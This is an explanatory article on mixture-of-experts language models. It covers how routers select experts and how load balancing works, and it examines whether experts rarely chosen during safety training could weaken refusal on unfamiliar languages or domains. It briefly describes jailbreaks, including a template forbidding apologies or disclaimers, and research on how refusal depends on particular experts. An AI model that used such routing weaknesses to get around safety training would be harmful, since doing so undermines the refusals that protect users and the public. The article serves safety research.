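# Rarely routed experts in mixture-of-experts models and safety under domain shift

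## How does a mixture-of-experts model choose its experts, and why might rarely chosen ones be a safety risk?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small component called the router picks a few experts to run. Because the other experts don't run, developers can build models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, that need only as much computation as a much smaller model. Most recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, work this way.

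Running only some of the experts on each input may make a model less safe. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but this training mostly adjusts the experts that run on the training examples. Text in another language, on another subject or in an unusual style may go to other experts, which may behave much as they did before the safety training. The architecture makes this problem possible but not certain.

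### Inside one layer

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, is a stack of layers that process each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues explain in *SEAL* (2026) that a dense transformer uses all its feed-forward parameters on every token, so a bigger network needs more computation per token.

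An MoE layer replaces that one feed-forward network with E parallel ones. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Many models also have one or more shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router decides. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, write the layer's output for a token vector x as

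$$y(x) = g_s(x)\,f_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

Here $f_s$ is the shared expert and $g_s$ is its gate, which is 1 in many models and 0 in models without a shared expert. $T_k(x)$ is the set of k selected experts, $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert i, and $w_i(x)$ is its weight. To get the weights, most routers first apply a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers $p_i$ that sum to one. Many models then divide each selected $p_i$ by the sum of the selected $p_i$, so that the weights again sum to one. Others skip this division, so the weights of their routed experts sum to less than one.

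Take a toy layer with four experts, k = 2 and a shared expert. For some token the router's raw scores are 2.3, 1.8, 1.1 and 0, which the softmax turns into about 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Experts 1 and 2 win. Their weights are 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Suppose expert 1 outputs (2, 0), expert 2 outputs (0, 4) and the shared expert outputs (1, 1). The layer's output is then

(1, 1) + 0.625 × (2, 0) + 0.375 × (0, 4) = (2.25, 2.5).

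The computer never evaluates experts 3 and 4, so they contribute nothing. The model adds the result to the token's vector and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. A token's route through the model is the series of these choices, one per layer, and each choice affects the scores in later layers.

Routing details vary between models. In Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each expert's score passes through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other experts' scores. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the model then adds a correction bias specific to each expert, selects the 16 experts with the highest sums, and computes the weights for their outputs from the scores without the bias.

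### How many experts there are

Mixtral-8x7B, an early open model from the French company Mistral, has 8 experts in each layer. OLMoE, a small research model, has 64, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026, *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*). The newest large models have many more. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, has 896 per layer, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. It keeps the layer structure of its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose model card lists 93 layers, all but one of them mixture-of-experts layers.

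| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | MoE layers | Routed experts in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 48 | 6,144 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 256 | 8 | 0 | 62 | 15,872 |
| Tencent's Hy4 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 77 | 19,712 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 896 | 16 | 2 | 92 | 82,432 |

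DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, selects 6 of 384 experts and adds one shared expert. A model of the same size from the Chinese company Meituan selects 12 from a pool of 768 ordinary experts and 128 "identity" experts, which pass the vector through unchanged.

If a router that picks k of E experts per token spread its choices evenly, each expert would run on k/E of all tokens. That share is a quarter in Mixtral, an eighth in OLMoE and under 2% in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since it is normal for an expert in the largest models to be unused on 98 of every 100 tokens, "rarely chosen" has to mean chosen rarely relative to this even share.

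### Load balancing, and what it leaves uneven

Without some correction, a router tends to send few tokens to most of its experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training gets more updates, becomes better at those tokens and so receives still more. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained 64-expert models without balancing and switched the training data to computer code halfway through. By the end, between 16% and 24% of the experts were receiving less than a hundredth of their fair share of tokens. These were single runs meant as a reference, but the pattern has long been known.

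Developers have two main ways of preventing it. The older one adds a penalty, the load-balancing loss, to the training objective:

$$L = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of all selections in a batch of text that went to expert i, and $P_i$ is the average softmax score of that expert over the batch. With perfectly even use the loss is 1. If a four-expert layer with k = 2 sent everything to the same two experts, with all the score split between them, it would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. The newer method, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), leaves the training objective alone. It gives each expert a bias that rises a little after every step in which the expert was underused and falls after every step in which it was overused. The bias changes which experts win selection and leaves their weights alone.

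Both methods even out use over a batch of text, and a batch usually mixes many kinds. Return to the toy layer and give it ten tokens of English prose and ten of code. Two experts run per token, so each text involves twenty selections:

| Tokens processed by | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose (10 tokens) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Code (10 tokens) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
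| Both together (20 tokens) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Over the whole data mixture, the router chooses all four experts equally often. Expert 4 hardly runs on prose alone but is chosen most often on code alone, so whether an expert in this layer is rare depends on the dataset.

How much of this unevenness survives training depends on which text the developers compute the loss over. If the average scores in the toy layer match the shares of selections, the loss is 1, its minimum, when computed over both texts together. It is 1.4 when computed on each text separately and then averaged, so training will push the router to spread both prose and code over all four experts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that common training software computed the loss over small batches because each processor handles only a few sequences at a time. They trained models with both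 small and large batches. With small batches, no expert's activation frequency exceeded 0.15 on the subject data they examined. With large mixed batches, many experts passed 0.2 on mathematics, and the models scored about two points higher on benchmarks. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer balancing over large mixed batches, which lets experts specialise but also leaves some of them idle on any one dataset.

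Hou and Yurtsever found this effect in OLMoE, a released model whose developers had trained it with a balancing loss. They continued its training without balancing. On text similar to that of its late pre-training, routing stayed fairly even, and the busiest expert in a layer received on average 2.14 times its fair share of tokens. After a switch to code, that figure rose to 6.76, so the busiest expert in each layer processed about 85% of tokens on average, while 28% of the experts received less than a quarter of their fair share. Some of the rise occurred because the router changed during the further training on code, so the result overstates the effect of new input alone.

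Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, avoided that problem by measuring a fixed model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on half a million tokens each of Wikipedia text and code. Its layers have 256 experts, and on each text at most one expert per layer went entirely unused. Yet the half of the experts used most on Wikipedia accounted for only 38% of the router's weight on code, compared with 81% for the half used most on code. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) similarly reports that, within one domain, a large model performs comparably well with half its experts deleted.

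OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, used an unusually heavy balancing penalty, about 900 times Mixtral's according to *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 32 experts gets close to 3.1% of the overall traffic, and differences between subjects are small, so rarely chosen experts are much less of a concern in this model.

An "expert" is not necessarily a specialist in a subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether experts specialise by subject at all, or whether routing mostly depends on the token's identity and its place in the syntax. For example, the router may often choose a particular expert for code because code contains many brackets.

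### Three measures of routing

The activation frequency of expert i on a dataset, written $p_i^{\text{data}}$ here to distinguish it from the softmax score, is the share of tokens for which the router selects that expert. In the toy table, expert 1 has a frequency of 0.9 on prose and 0.1 on code. Because the router selects k experts for every token, the frequencies in a layer sum to k. Some researchers, including Siddiky and colleagues, divide by the number of selections instead of the number of tokens, so the frequencies sum to one and expert 1 has a frequency of 0.45 on prose. Papers use "frequency" for both measures, which differ by a factor of k.

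To compare two datasets, one can measure the overlap between the most-used experts on each. The Jaccard overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The two most-used experts in the toy layer are {1, 2} on prose and {3, 4} on code, which gives 0. The three most-used are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. The result depends heavily on how many experts are counted, so an overlap figure means very little without the size of the sets. In DeepSeek-R1, *PreMoE* (2025) found that different domains share 80–86% of their top 128 experts but only 4–16% of their top two.

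Chen and Yao report the fraction of the 64 busiest experts on Wikipedia that were also among the 64 busiest on code. It was 0.164, or ten to eleven experts, whereas random sets would share 16 on average. The corresponding Jaccard similarities are about 0.09 and 0.14.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids any cut-off by comparing the whole distributions. Let P and Q be each expert's share of the selections on the two datasets, and M their average. Then

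$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when they have no expert in common. In the toy layer, P is (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05), Q is the same list reversed and M is 0.25 throughout, so the divergence is 0.225. These values are in nats, which use natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.325 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. Chen and Yao measured 0.258 nats between Wikipedia and code, averaged over layers, which is higher than in the toy layer. The divergence in their model grew with depth, from 0.135 in the lowest layer to 0.338 in the highest.

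All three measures describe how much an expert is used. Siddiky and colleagues stress that this differs from its influence, since a rarely selected expert may be pivotal to a particular behaviour and a constantly selected one may matter little to it.

### From training to refusal

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Safety training is fine-tuning on examples of how to handle harmful requests. Its most visible result is refusal, as when the model declines to give instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak rewords a harmful request or surrounds it with other text in a way that gets the model to comply anyway. One published template that Potraghloo and colleagues use forbids the model to apologise or add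 disclaimers.

Safety data is far narrower than pre-training data, so load balancing over the pre-training mixture doesn't ensure that safety examples reach every expert. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) notes that an expert gets gradients, the corrections that change its parameters, only from the tokens it processes. An expert's exposure is the number of safety-training tokens it processes. If there were a million of these tokens, an OLMoE expert with an equal share would process 125,000 of them, and one chosen for 1% of the tokens would process 10,000.

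### The rare-expert hypothesis

The hypothesis is that experts seldom chosen in safety training can dominate on unfamiliar input and produce unsafe behaviour. It consists of four claims that must all be true of the same experts.

1. **Low exposure.** Some experts process so little of the safety data that the training leaves them nearly unchanged.
2. **Routing shift towards them.** Unfamiliar input sends many more tokens to these experts. Different routing alone does not suffice, since the tokens might go to other experts that safety training did reach.
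3. **Unsafe behaviour.** When these experts run, they push the model towards complying with harmful requests, or at least fail to supply something that refusal needs.
4. **Enough weight.** Their contribution to the output is large enough to change what the model writes.

If the prose row of the toy table represents the safety data and the code row represents what users later type, the table meets the exposure and routing conditions. Expert 4 processed one in ten safety tokens but runs on nine in ten user tokens. The worry is therefore coherent, but the table doesn't show what expert 4 does.

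The claim about unsafe behaviour looks like the most doubtful step. An expert that safety training barely changed remains close to its pre-trained state, which need not be harmful. It may handle punctuation or verb endings and have no bearing on refusal. Safety training also changes parts that every token passes through, such as attention and any shared experts, and refusal may depend mostly on those parts. Some researchers propose concentrating safety training in the shared experts because every token passes through them.

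On average, a single expert in one layer seems to have fairly little influence. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the top-scoring expert in each of the 40 layers carries roughly a quarter of that layer's routed weight. But Chen and Yao found that the choice of experts matters a great deal collectively. Giving the eight selected experts equal weights raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 50%, while picking eight at random raised it by 1,667%. Because the random choice replaced experts throughout the model at once, this result supports the hypothesis that many under-exposed experts cause damage together, but is weak evidence that a single neglected expert does.

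If the hypothesis is true, ordinary safety testing is poorly suited to detecting it. Suppose the router never selects a certain expert for any token in a test's prompts or answers. That expert's term in the formula above is then missing from every output. Replacing the expert with any other network, even one trained to help with every request, would leave the model's answers and score unchanged. Even a perfect score is therefore evidence only about the experts in the layer that ran. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) argues that safety training has the same problem, because a model can improve on its safety objective while the experts responsible for unsafe answers remain uncorrected.

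Few experts probably go entirely untested in a long test, given how few went unused in Chen and Yao's measurements. It is more likely that some experts process too few tokens to be tested well. A test of 500 exchanges at 100 tokens each contains 50,000 tokens. In OLMoE, an expert with its fair share would process 6,250 of them. An expert with a frequency of 0.001 would process about 50, which might all be commas, and testers would learn almost nothing from them about how the expert affects a paragraph of Swahili or a block of code. Testing every combination of experts is even less feasible, since a single OLMoE layer can choose its 8 experts from 64 in about 4.4 billion ways. Dense models have a milder form of this problem. Any network can behave differently on inputs unlike those in the test, but every feed-forward parameter in a dense model helped produce the answers that the testers saw.

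## How much safety training does a rarely chosen expert receive?

A short calculation shows that an expert receives safety training in proportion to how often the router picks it on the safety data. The effect on behaviour is harder to determine, because optimisers rescale small corrections, fine-tuning changes which experts run, and much of the model lies outside the routed experts.

### Gradient and number of updates

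Fine-tuning measures the model's error on each example with a loss ℓ and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The gradient gives that direction. In the layer formula above, expert i affects the output y(x) only through the term $w_i(x) f_i(x)$, and only when it belongs to the selected set $T_k(x)$. For a token on which it runs, the gradient of its parameters $\theta_i$ is

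$$Z_i(x) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y(x)}\; w_i(x)\; \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The first factor is how the loss changes with the layer's output, the second is the router's weight for the expert, and the third is how the expert's output changes with its parameters. On every other token the gradient is zero. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, average over all tokens and get

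$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{i \in T_k(x)\}\, Z_i(x)\big] = p_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[Z_i(x) \mid i \in T_k(x)\big]$$

Here L is the average loss, $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the router selects the expert and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is from now on the expert's activation frequency on the training data. So an expert's gradient is its frequency times its average gradient when selected. In the toy layer, expert 4 ran on one of ten prose tokens. If one of the expert's parameters had a gradient of 2 on that token, its average gradient over the ten tokens would be 0.2. The factor $w_i(x)$ can shrink the gradient further, since an expert that barely makes the top k gets a small weight.

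The same frequency governs the number of updates. Suppose that each training step uses one token, and let $N_i(T)$ be the number of steps, out of T, on which expert i runs. Its expected value is $T p_i$. He and colleagues add a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of random events strays from its average:

$$\Pr\big(N_i(T) \le (1-\delta)\,T p_i\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\, T p_i\right), \qquad 0 < \delta < 1$$

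The chance that an expert falls short of its expected number of updates by a fraction δ or more decreases exponentially as that number grows. With 5,000 expected updates, the chance of getting 4,500 or fewer is below one in 70 billion. With 50 expected, the chance of getting 25 or fewer is at most 0.2%.

This inequality rules out large shortfalls in the number of updates an expert gets. To support the worry that rare experts get too little safety training, we need to show that they won't get many more updates than expected, which a similar Chernoff bound does. Both bounds assume that routing choices are independent from token to token, which He and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. Neighbouring words tend to share a language and a subject, so an expert might get nearly all its updates from three or four documents, and the number of updates varies more than the bounds suggest.

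As an illustration, suppose a layer picks 8 of 128 experts for each token and the safety dataset has 10 million tokens. If the router chose evenly, every expert would have a frequency of 1/16 and process 625,000 tokens. An expert with a frequency of 0.0005 would process only 5,000. If that expert had a frequency of 0.2 on text in another language, it would run 400 times as often on that text as in safety training. If users then sent one million tokens in that language, the expert would process 200,000 of them, 40 times as many as in all of its safety training.

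### Measured frequencies, and a missing measurement

The 0.0005 in this example is invented, but measurements on ordinary data do show long tails. In tests by He and colleagues on a set of maths problems, a few experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 per layer, took more than 10% each, while the rest tailed off from below 2% towards zero. These figures appear to be shares of selections. An even share would be 1.6%, so only the experts near zero are rarely chosen. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Sparsely-Activated Large Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one first-layer expert in LLaMA-MoE, which has 16 experts per layer, ran on less than 5% of tokens. On school maths problems, three experts dominated the first layer, while use in the 31st layer was fairly even.

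Researchers describe similarly uneven expert use in opposite terms. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts run equally often and approaches 1 when a few process nearly all the tokens. He and colleagues measured 0.43 and call the pattern "winner-take-most". Chen and Yao measured 0.58 on Wikipedia text and 0.49 on code in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and call the model's load well balanced. A coefficient for a whole layer gives little information about its least-used experts.

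None of these datasets is a safety dataset. No published study seems to report how often each expert is activated over safety-training data or preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. The nearest measurements use prompts at test time. *SAFEx* (2025) estimates how often each expert in three released models runs on harmful prompts, and focuses on the most used experts. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports expert use by safety category for a model built specially to give safe answers. Its least-used expert still had 2.31% of the activity, where an even share would be 5.6%. That is reassuring for this model, but its designers trained the router for that purpose, and the figures cover routing in the first layer only.

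Anyone with the weights of an open model and a public safety dataset could make the missing measurement with little compute. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, compared expert use on small samples of a dataset with expert use on a large one. For a dataset of coding tasks, three of four models needed fewer than 100 examples to give a stable pattern, and Mixtral needed about 1,000. Busy experts dominate such a comparison, so rare ones need more text. Recording 100 uses of an expert with a frequency of 0.0005 takes about 200,000 tokens, which is still very little.

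### What batches and optimisers change

Real training steps use many tokens at once. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Meta team trained a family of small models for phones from start to finish, including fine-tuning on about 126 billion tokens in batches of 2.1 million. Safety data made up 9.4% of the fine-tuning mix. If safety examples are of average length, that is nearly 12 billion safety tokens, over a thousand times more than in the illustrative example. An expert chosen for safety tokens with a frequency of 0.0005 would process about 100 of them in every batch and 6 million overall. Safety data would update it at practically every step, so with large batches the count $N_i(T)$ is no longer what limits a rare expert.

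Many of these tokens are repeats, though. The safety collections held about half a million of the more than 80 million examples, and the team sampled them at roughly 15 times their share of the total. A network usually learns less from repeated examples than from new ones.

The factor $p_i$ in the gradient also slows a rare expert's learning by less than its size suggests. The team trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If an expert's gradients are all 125 times smaller, both numbers become 125 times smaller and the step stays the same. However, a rare expert's gradient is noisier because it averages over fewer tokens, and AdamW's scaling doesn't remove this noise. Where noise dominates, the useful part of each step falls with the square root of the expert's frequency. An expert 125 times rarer than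 average would then learn about 11 times more slowly, rather than 125 times.

The optimiser's rescaling helps most when safety training is a separate stage. In a mixed run, the typical size of the gradient depends on everything the expert processes. Suppose an expert has a frequency of 0.0005 on the safety data and 0.1 on the other 90.6% of a mix like Meta's. Only about one in 1,900 of its tokens would then come from safety examples, and the optimiser would scale its steps to the gradients from the rest. An expert that is rarely chosen on safety data but often chosen on code therefore benefits less from the rescaling than one that is rarely chosen on any data.

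He and colleagues measured gradients during training and found them smaller in ordinary routed experts than in experts they forced to run on every token. This agrees with the formula. But they averaged over all the routed experts, so the measurement doesn't distinguish rarely chosen experts from frequently chosen ones.

### Combinations that never occur in training

Even if every expert had plenty of exposure, most combinations of experts would have none. A layer can choose 8 of 128 experts in

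$$\binom{128}{8} = \frac{128!}{8!\,120!} \approx 1.43 \text{ trillion}$$

ways. Each token uses one combination per layer, so 10 million safety tokens can cover at most one combination in 143,000. Developers may train each expert and still never test how a given eight behave together.

Rarely chosen experts can run together far less often than each runs individually. Such a layer has 8,128 possible pairs of experts, and each token uses 28 of them. With even routing, every pair would occur on about 34,000 of the 10 million tokens, which seems ample. But if two experts each had a frequency of 0.0005 and the router picked them independently, they would run together on only two or three tokens in the whole dataset. If both had a frequency of 0.2 in some other language, they would run together on 4% of tokens there, or 160,000 times as often.

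An untested combination of experts is not necessarily dangerous. The layer adds up its experts' outputs, and for a given token vector, no expert's output depends on which others run. Only the later layers, which receive the sum, can respond badly to an unfamiliar mixture, and they sometimes do. When Chen and Yao drew eight experts at random in proportion to the router's scores, instead of taking the top eight, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 310%. But the top eight of that model's 256 experts hold only 18% of the total score, so a random draw consists mostly of experts the router ranked low. This disturbs the model much more than new input does, because the router still selects the highest-scoring experts for new input.

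### What rare experts contain

Whether safety training reached the rare experts matters much only if those experts have learned something useful. The main evidence that they have comes from pruning, which means deleting experts to save memory. He et al. ranked the experts in two models by how often they were activated, kept the most active, and averaged the pruned models' scores on seven sets of maths problems. Each token still used 4 experts in gpt-oss-20b and 6 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

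| Share of experts kept | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Busiest 75% | 64.5 | 69.4 |
| Busiest 50% | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| Busiest 37.5% | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Busiest 25% | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Deleting the least-used quarter of experts lowered the average score by 13.4 points in one model and 10.3 in the other, a relative loss of 17% and 13%. The loss varied greatly between problem sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite dropped from 82.6 to 49.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only from 94.3 to 93.2 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Choosing which experts to delete by the size of their outputs instead of how often they were used gave nearly the same averages. He and colleagues conclude that rarely used experts hold indispensable knowledge.

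That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. The heavy balancing penalty in gpt-oss-20b keeps the use of its experts nearly equal, so the least-used quarter were probably not chosen very rarely, which makes the DeepSeek result the better test. He and colleagues also report no comparison with deleting a random quarter of the experts or the most-used quarter. Deleting an expert may do harm even if that expert stores no knowledge of its own.

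Chen, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned the 64 busiest experts of LLaMA-MoE for ten rounds, once with the other experts kept but not trained and once with them removed. The model without them did clearly worse. Their explanation is that tokens pass through rarely used experts on the way to the busy ones, so removing the rare experts causes an early error that grows from layer to layer. If this is right, rare experts are necessary for processing those tokens correctly, regardless of what they store.

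Pruning by language gives more specific evidence, because an expert can be rarely used in one language and important in another. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) varies the language of the text used to decide which experts to delete. English performance held up whatever the language of that text, but Lithuanian performance held up only when the text was in Lithuanian or a mixture. In the worst case, deleting a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts based on English parliamentary text reduced its Lithuanian reading comprehension to chance. Much of the model's Lithuanian ability evidently depended on some experts that looked dispensable in English.

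Other pruning studies found far less dependence on language. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), choosing experts using English text stayed competitive in seven languages under moderate pruning and fell behind only when few experts remained. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) reports that many of the same experts were identified as removable across different languages, and that translation held up in languages not used to choose them. The models, languages and tasks all differ, so the three results may not conflict. Together they suggest that some models keep abilities in experts rarely chosen for English text, though this would need to be checked for any particular model. The results also concern only ability, and an expert that helps a model read Lithuanian has no obvious tendency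 to help with weapons in Lithuanian.

### Fine-tuning changes which experts run

Training can change the frequency $p_i$, which we have so far treated as fixed. Chen, Huang and colleagues recorded expert use in their smallest model after pre-training, after a middle stage on more specialised text and after fine-tuning. Each layer had 60 routed experts and ran 4 of them per token. More experts were active after each successive stage, although code, maths and general knowledge still tended to activate different ones. This makes rare experts less of a concern, because an expert that was idle at the end of pre-training may have had a good deal of exposure by the end of fine-tuning.

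The evidence is limited to heat maps for one small model, on three kinds of text that did not include safety data. The broadening may also depend on the training method. During fine-tuning, Meta's team kept using bias-based load balancing, which pushes tokens towards underused experts. When Hou and Yurtsever continued OLMoE's training on code without balancing, the model's expert use on that code became much narrower. A developer who drops balancing for the safety stage might see the same narrowing.

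*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports a second case of broadening. It classifies experts as specific to Hebrew, specific to English or shared. After further training on text enriched with Hebrew, 87 of 128 experts were shared in a Qwen model, and 123 and 127 in two Nemotron models. Safety data that is mostly English would do much less than this Hebrew-enriched text to make a router spread Hebrew over the experts that handle English refusals.

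Expert use can change even when the router does not. Wang and colleagues froze the router, a common way to keep training stable, and fine-tuned the attention layers, the experts or both. Training attention changed expert use the most and training only the experts changed it the least, because attention determines the vectors that the router scores. In Mixtral, the changes were largest in the first 4 and last 8 of its 32 layers. He and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning works partly by sending tokens to different experts. Safety training could therefore raise a rarely chosen expert's exposure to training or lower it further. It could also improve refusals merely by routing harmful requests away from experts that remain unsafe.

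### From low exposure to unsafe behaviour

Even if safety training leaves an expert almost unchanged, it still changes the parts of the model that process every token, unless developers freeze them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, routed experts hold about 90% of all parameters, but the eight that run on a given token contain only about 1.0 billion. Attention, embeddings, shared experts and a few smaller parts contain about 2.4 billion. These parts also produce the rare expert's input, so its output may change after safety training even if its own parameters do not.

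The shared expert may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because in the same model a gate scales down its output. Chen and Yao found that this gate averages between 0.15 and 0.18, rising to about 0.4 in the last layer. The router is also a partial exception. It scores every expert for every token, but in models that make the selected weights sum to one, the scores of unselected experts don't affect the output, so training on that token doesn't correct them, except through any balancing term. The part of the router that determines when a rare expert runs may therefore be nearly as undertrained as the expert itself.

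The effect of a neglected expert also depends on its layer. If attention and the early layers have already turned a token's vector towards refusal by the tenth layer, a neglected expert in the thirtieth adds only one small term to a mostly settled result. This argument is weaker for an expert near the input. In LLaMA-MoE, experts were used most unevenly in the first layer, before any refusal could have formed.

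A rare expert may also need very little training, or none. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) reports that training only the router made models much better at relying on the text provided to them. Selecting different experts was enough to change behaviour, without changing the experts' parameters. If refusal works in a similar way, safety training has to strengthen it in the parts of the model that already produce it, and can leave the other experts unchanged. *GateBreaker* (2025) gives some support for this, reporting that refusal depends mostly on frequently used experts and that removing little-used ones has little effect on refusals or even increases them.

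He and colleagues also provide an indirect test, though they ran it for another purpose. They compared several methods, including ESFT, which trains the experts most active on the new data and freezes the rest. In seven comparisons on maths, the average score with ESFT was between 1.5 points lower and 0.7 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. A model can evidently learn a task almost as well with its rarer experts frozen. It could therefore learn to refuse without changes to its rare experts, and a test on requests similar to those in training would give nearly the same score whether or not those experts had changed.

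Fine-tuning OLMoE on common-sense questions lowered its average score on the maths problems from 17.8 to 11.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 11.7 with ESFT. If the frozen experts had protected the model's behaviour on other subjects, ESFT should have preserved much more of its maths ability. The result counts somewhat against the idea that neglected experts keep a model's old behaviour intact on unfamiliar input. But losing a skill is easier than carrying a new one over to another subject, which is what a model must do to refuse in an unfamiliar setting.

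## How does the choice of experts change with language and subject?

Text in another language goes to partly different experts, mostly in a model's first and last layers. In the middle layers, a language that the model handles well uses nearly the same experts as English. A change of subject usually has a smaller effect. The rare-expert hypothesis also requires that safety data seldom reaches the experts that gain tokens, and published measurements only partly show whether this is true.

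### What the router responds to

A router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P to score the experts, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the bound

$$\|P h_i - P h_j\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

and derive a tighter version. Here $\|h_i - h_j\|$ is the distance between two tokens' vectors and $\|P\|$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the vectors are close, the router picks mostly the same experts.

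Tokens whose vectors are far apart may still go to the same experts. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5), where the third number records the language, and the router's matrix has only zeros in its third column. Both tokens then get identical scores. Swahili text goes to different experts from English text only if the matrix gives weight to whatever distinguishes their vectors. In five released models, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that similar vectors had similar scores, but so did some dissimilar ones.

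In a simplified model, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that load balancing pushes the router to ignore any component shared by all the vectors in a batch. If a batch were entirely Swahili, a router that chose experts by language would overload a few of them and raise the loss. A batch of many languages creates much less pressure to ignore language. This may explain why Qiu and colleagues saw less specialisation with small batches. It also suggests that language-specific experts are more likely in models balanced over large mixed batches.

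### How routing differs between languages

The most detailed comparison, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which selects 2 of 16 experts in each of 32 layers. It compares English with 12 other languages using FLORES-200, a collection of passages translated into many languages. Because each passage has the same meaning in every language, differences in subject can't explain differences in routing.

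For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's softmax scores over all tokens to get a profile q, which gives every expert's share of the total score. They then compared the English profile with that of the translation by a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D = \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(q^{\text{eng}}, q^{\text{lang}})}{\ln E - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(q^{\text{eng}}) + H(q^{\text{lang}})\right]}$$

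Here E is the number of experts and $H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$ is the entropy of a profile. Entropy is 0 when one expert has the whole score and ln E when all have equal shares. The division is necessary because entropy falls with depth, and profiles concentrated on fewer experts can diverge more. Without it, the later layers would look more language-specific partly because their profiles are more concentrated.

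In Qwen3, the divergence from English followed a U-shape for every language, high in the first and last layers and low between them. The other models showed the same general pattern, with exceptions:

- In gpt-oss-20b, the divergence was higher in the first layers than in the last.
- Phi-3.5-MoE sent every language to the same few experts in its first layer, so the U-shape appears only without the first two layers. The researchers could not explain this and suspect poor load balancing.
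- OLMoE, trained almost entirely on English, showed the U-shape clearly for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

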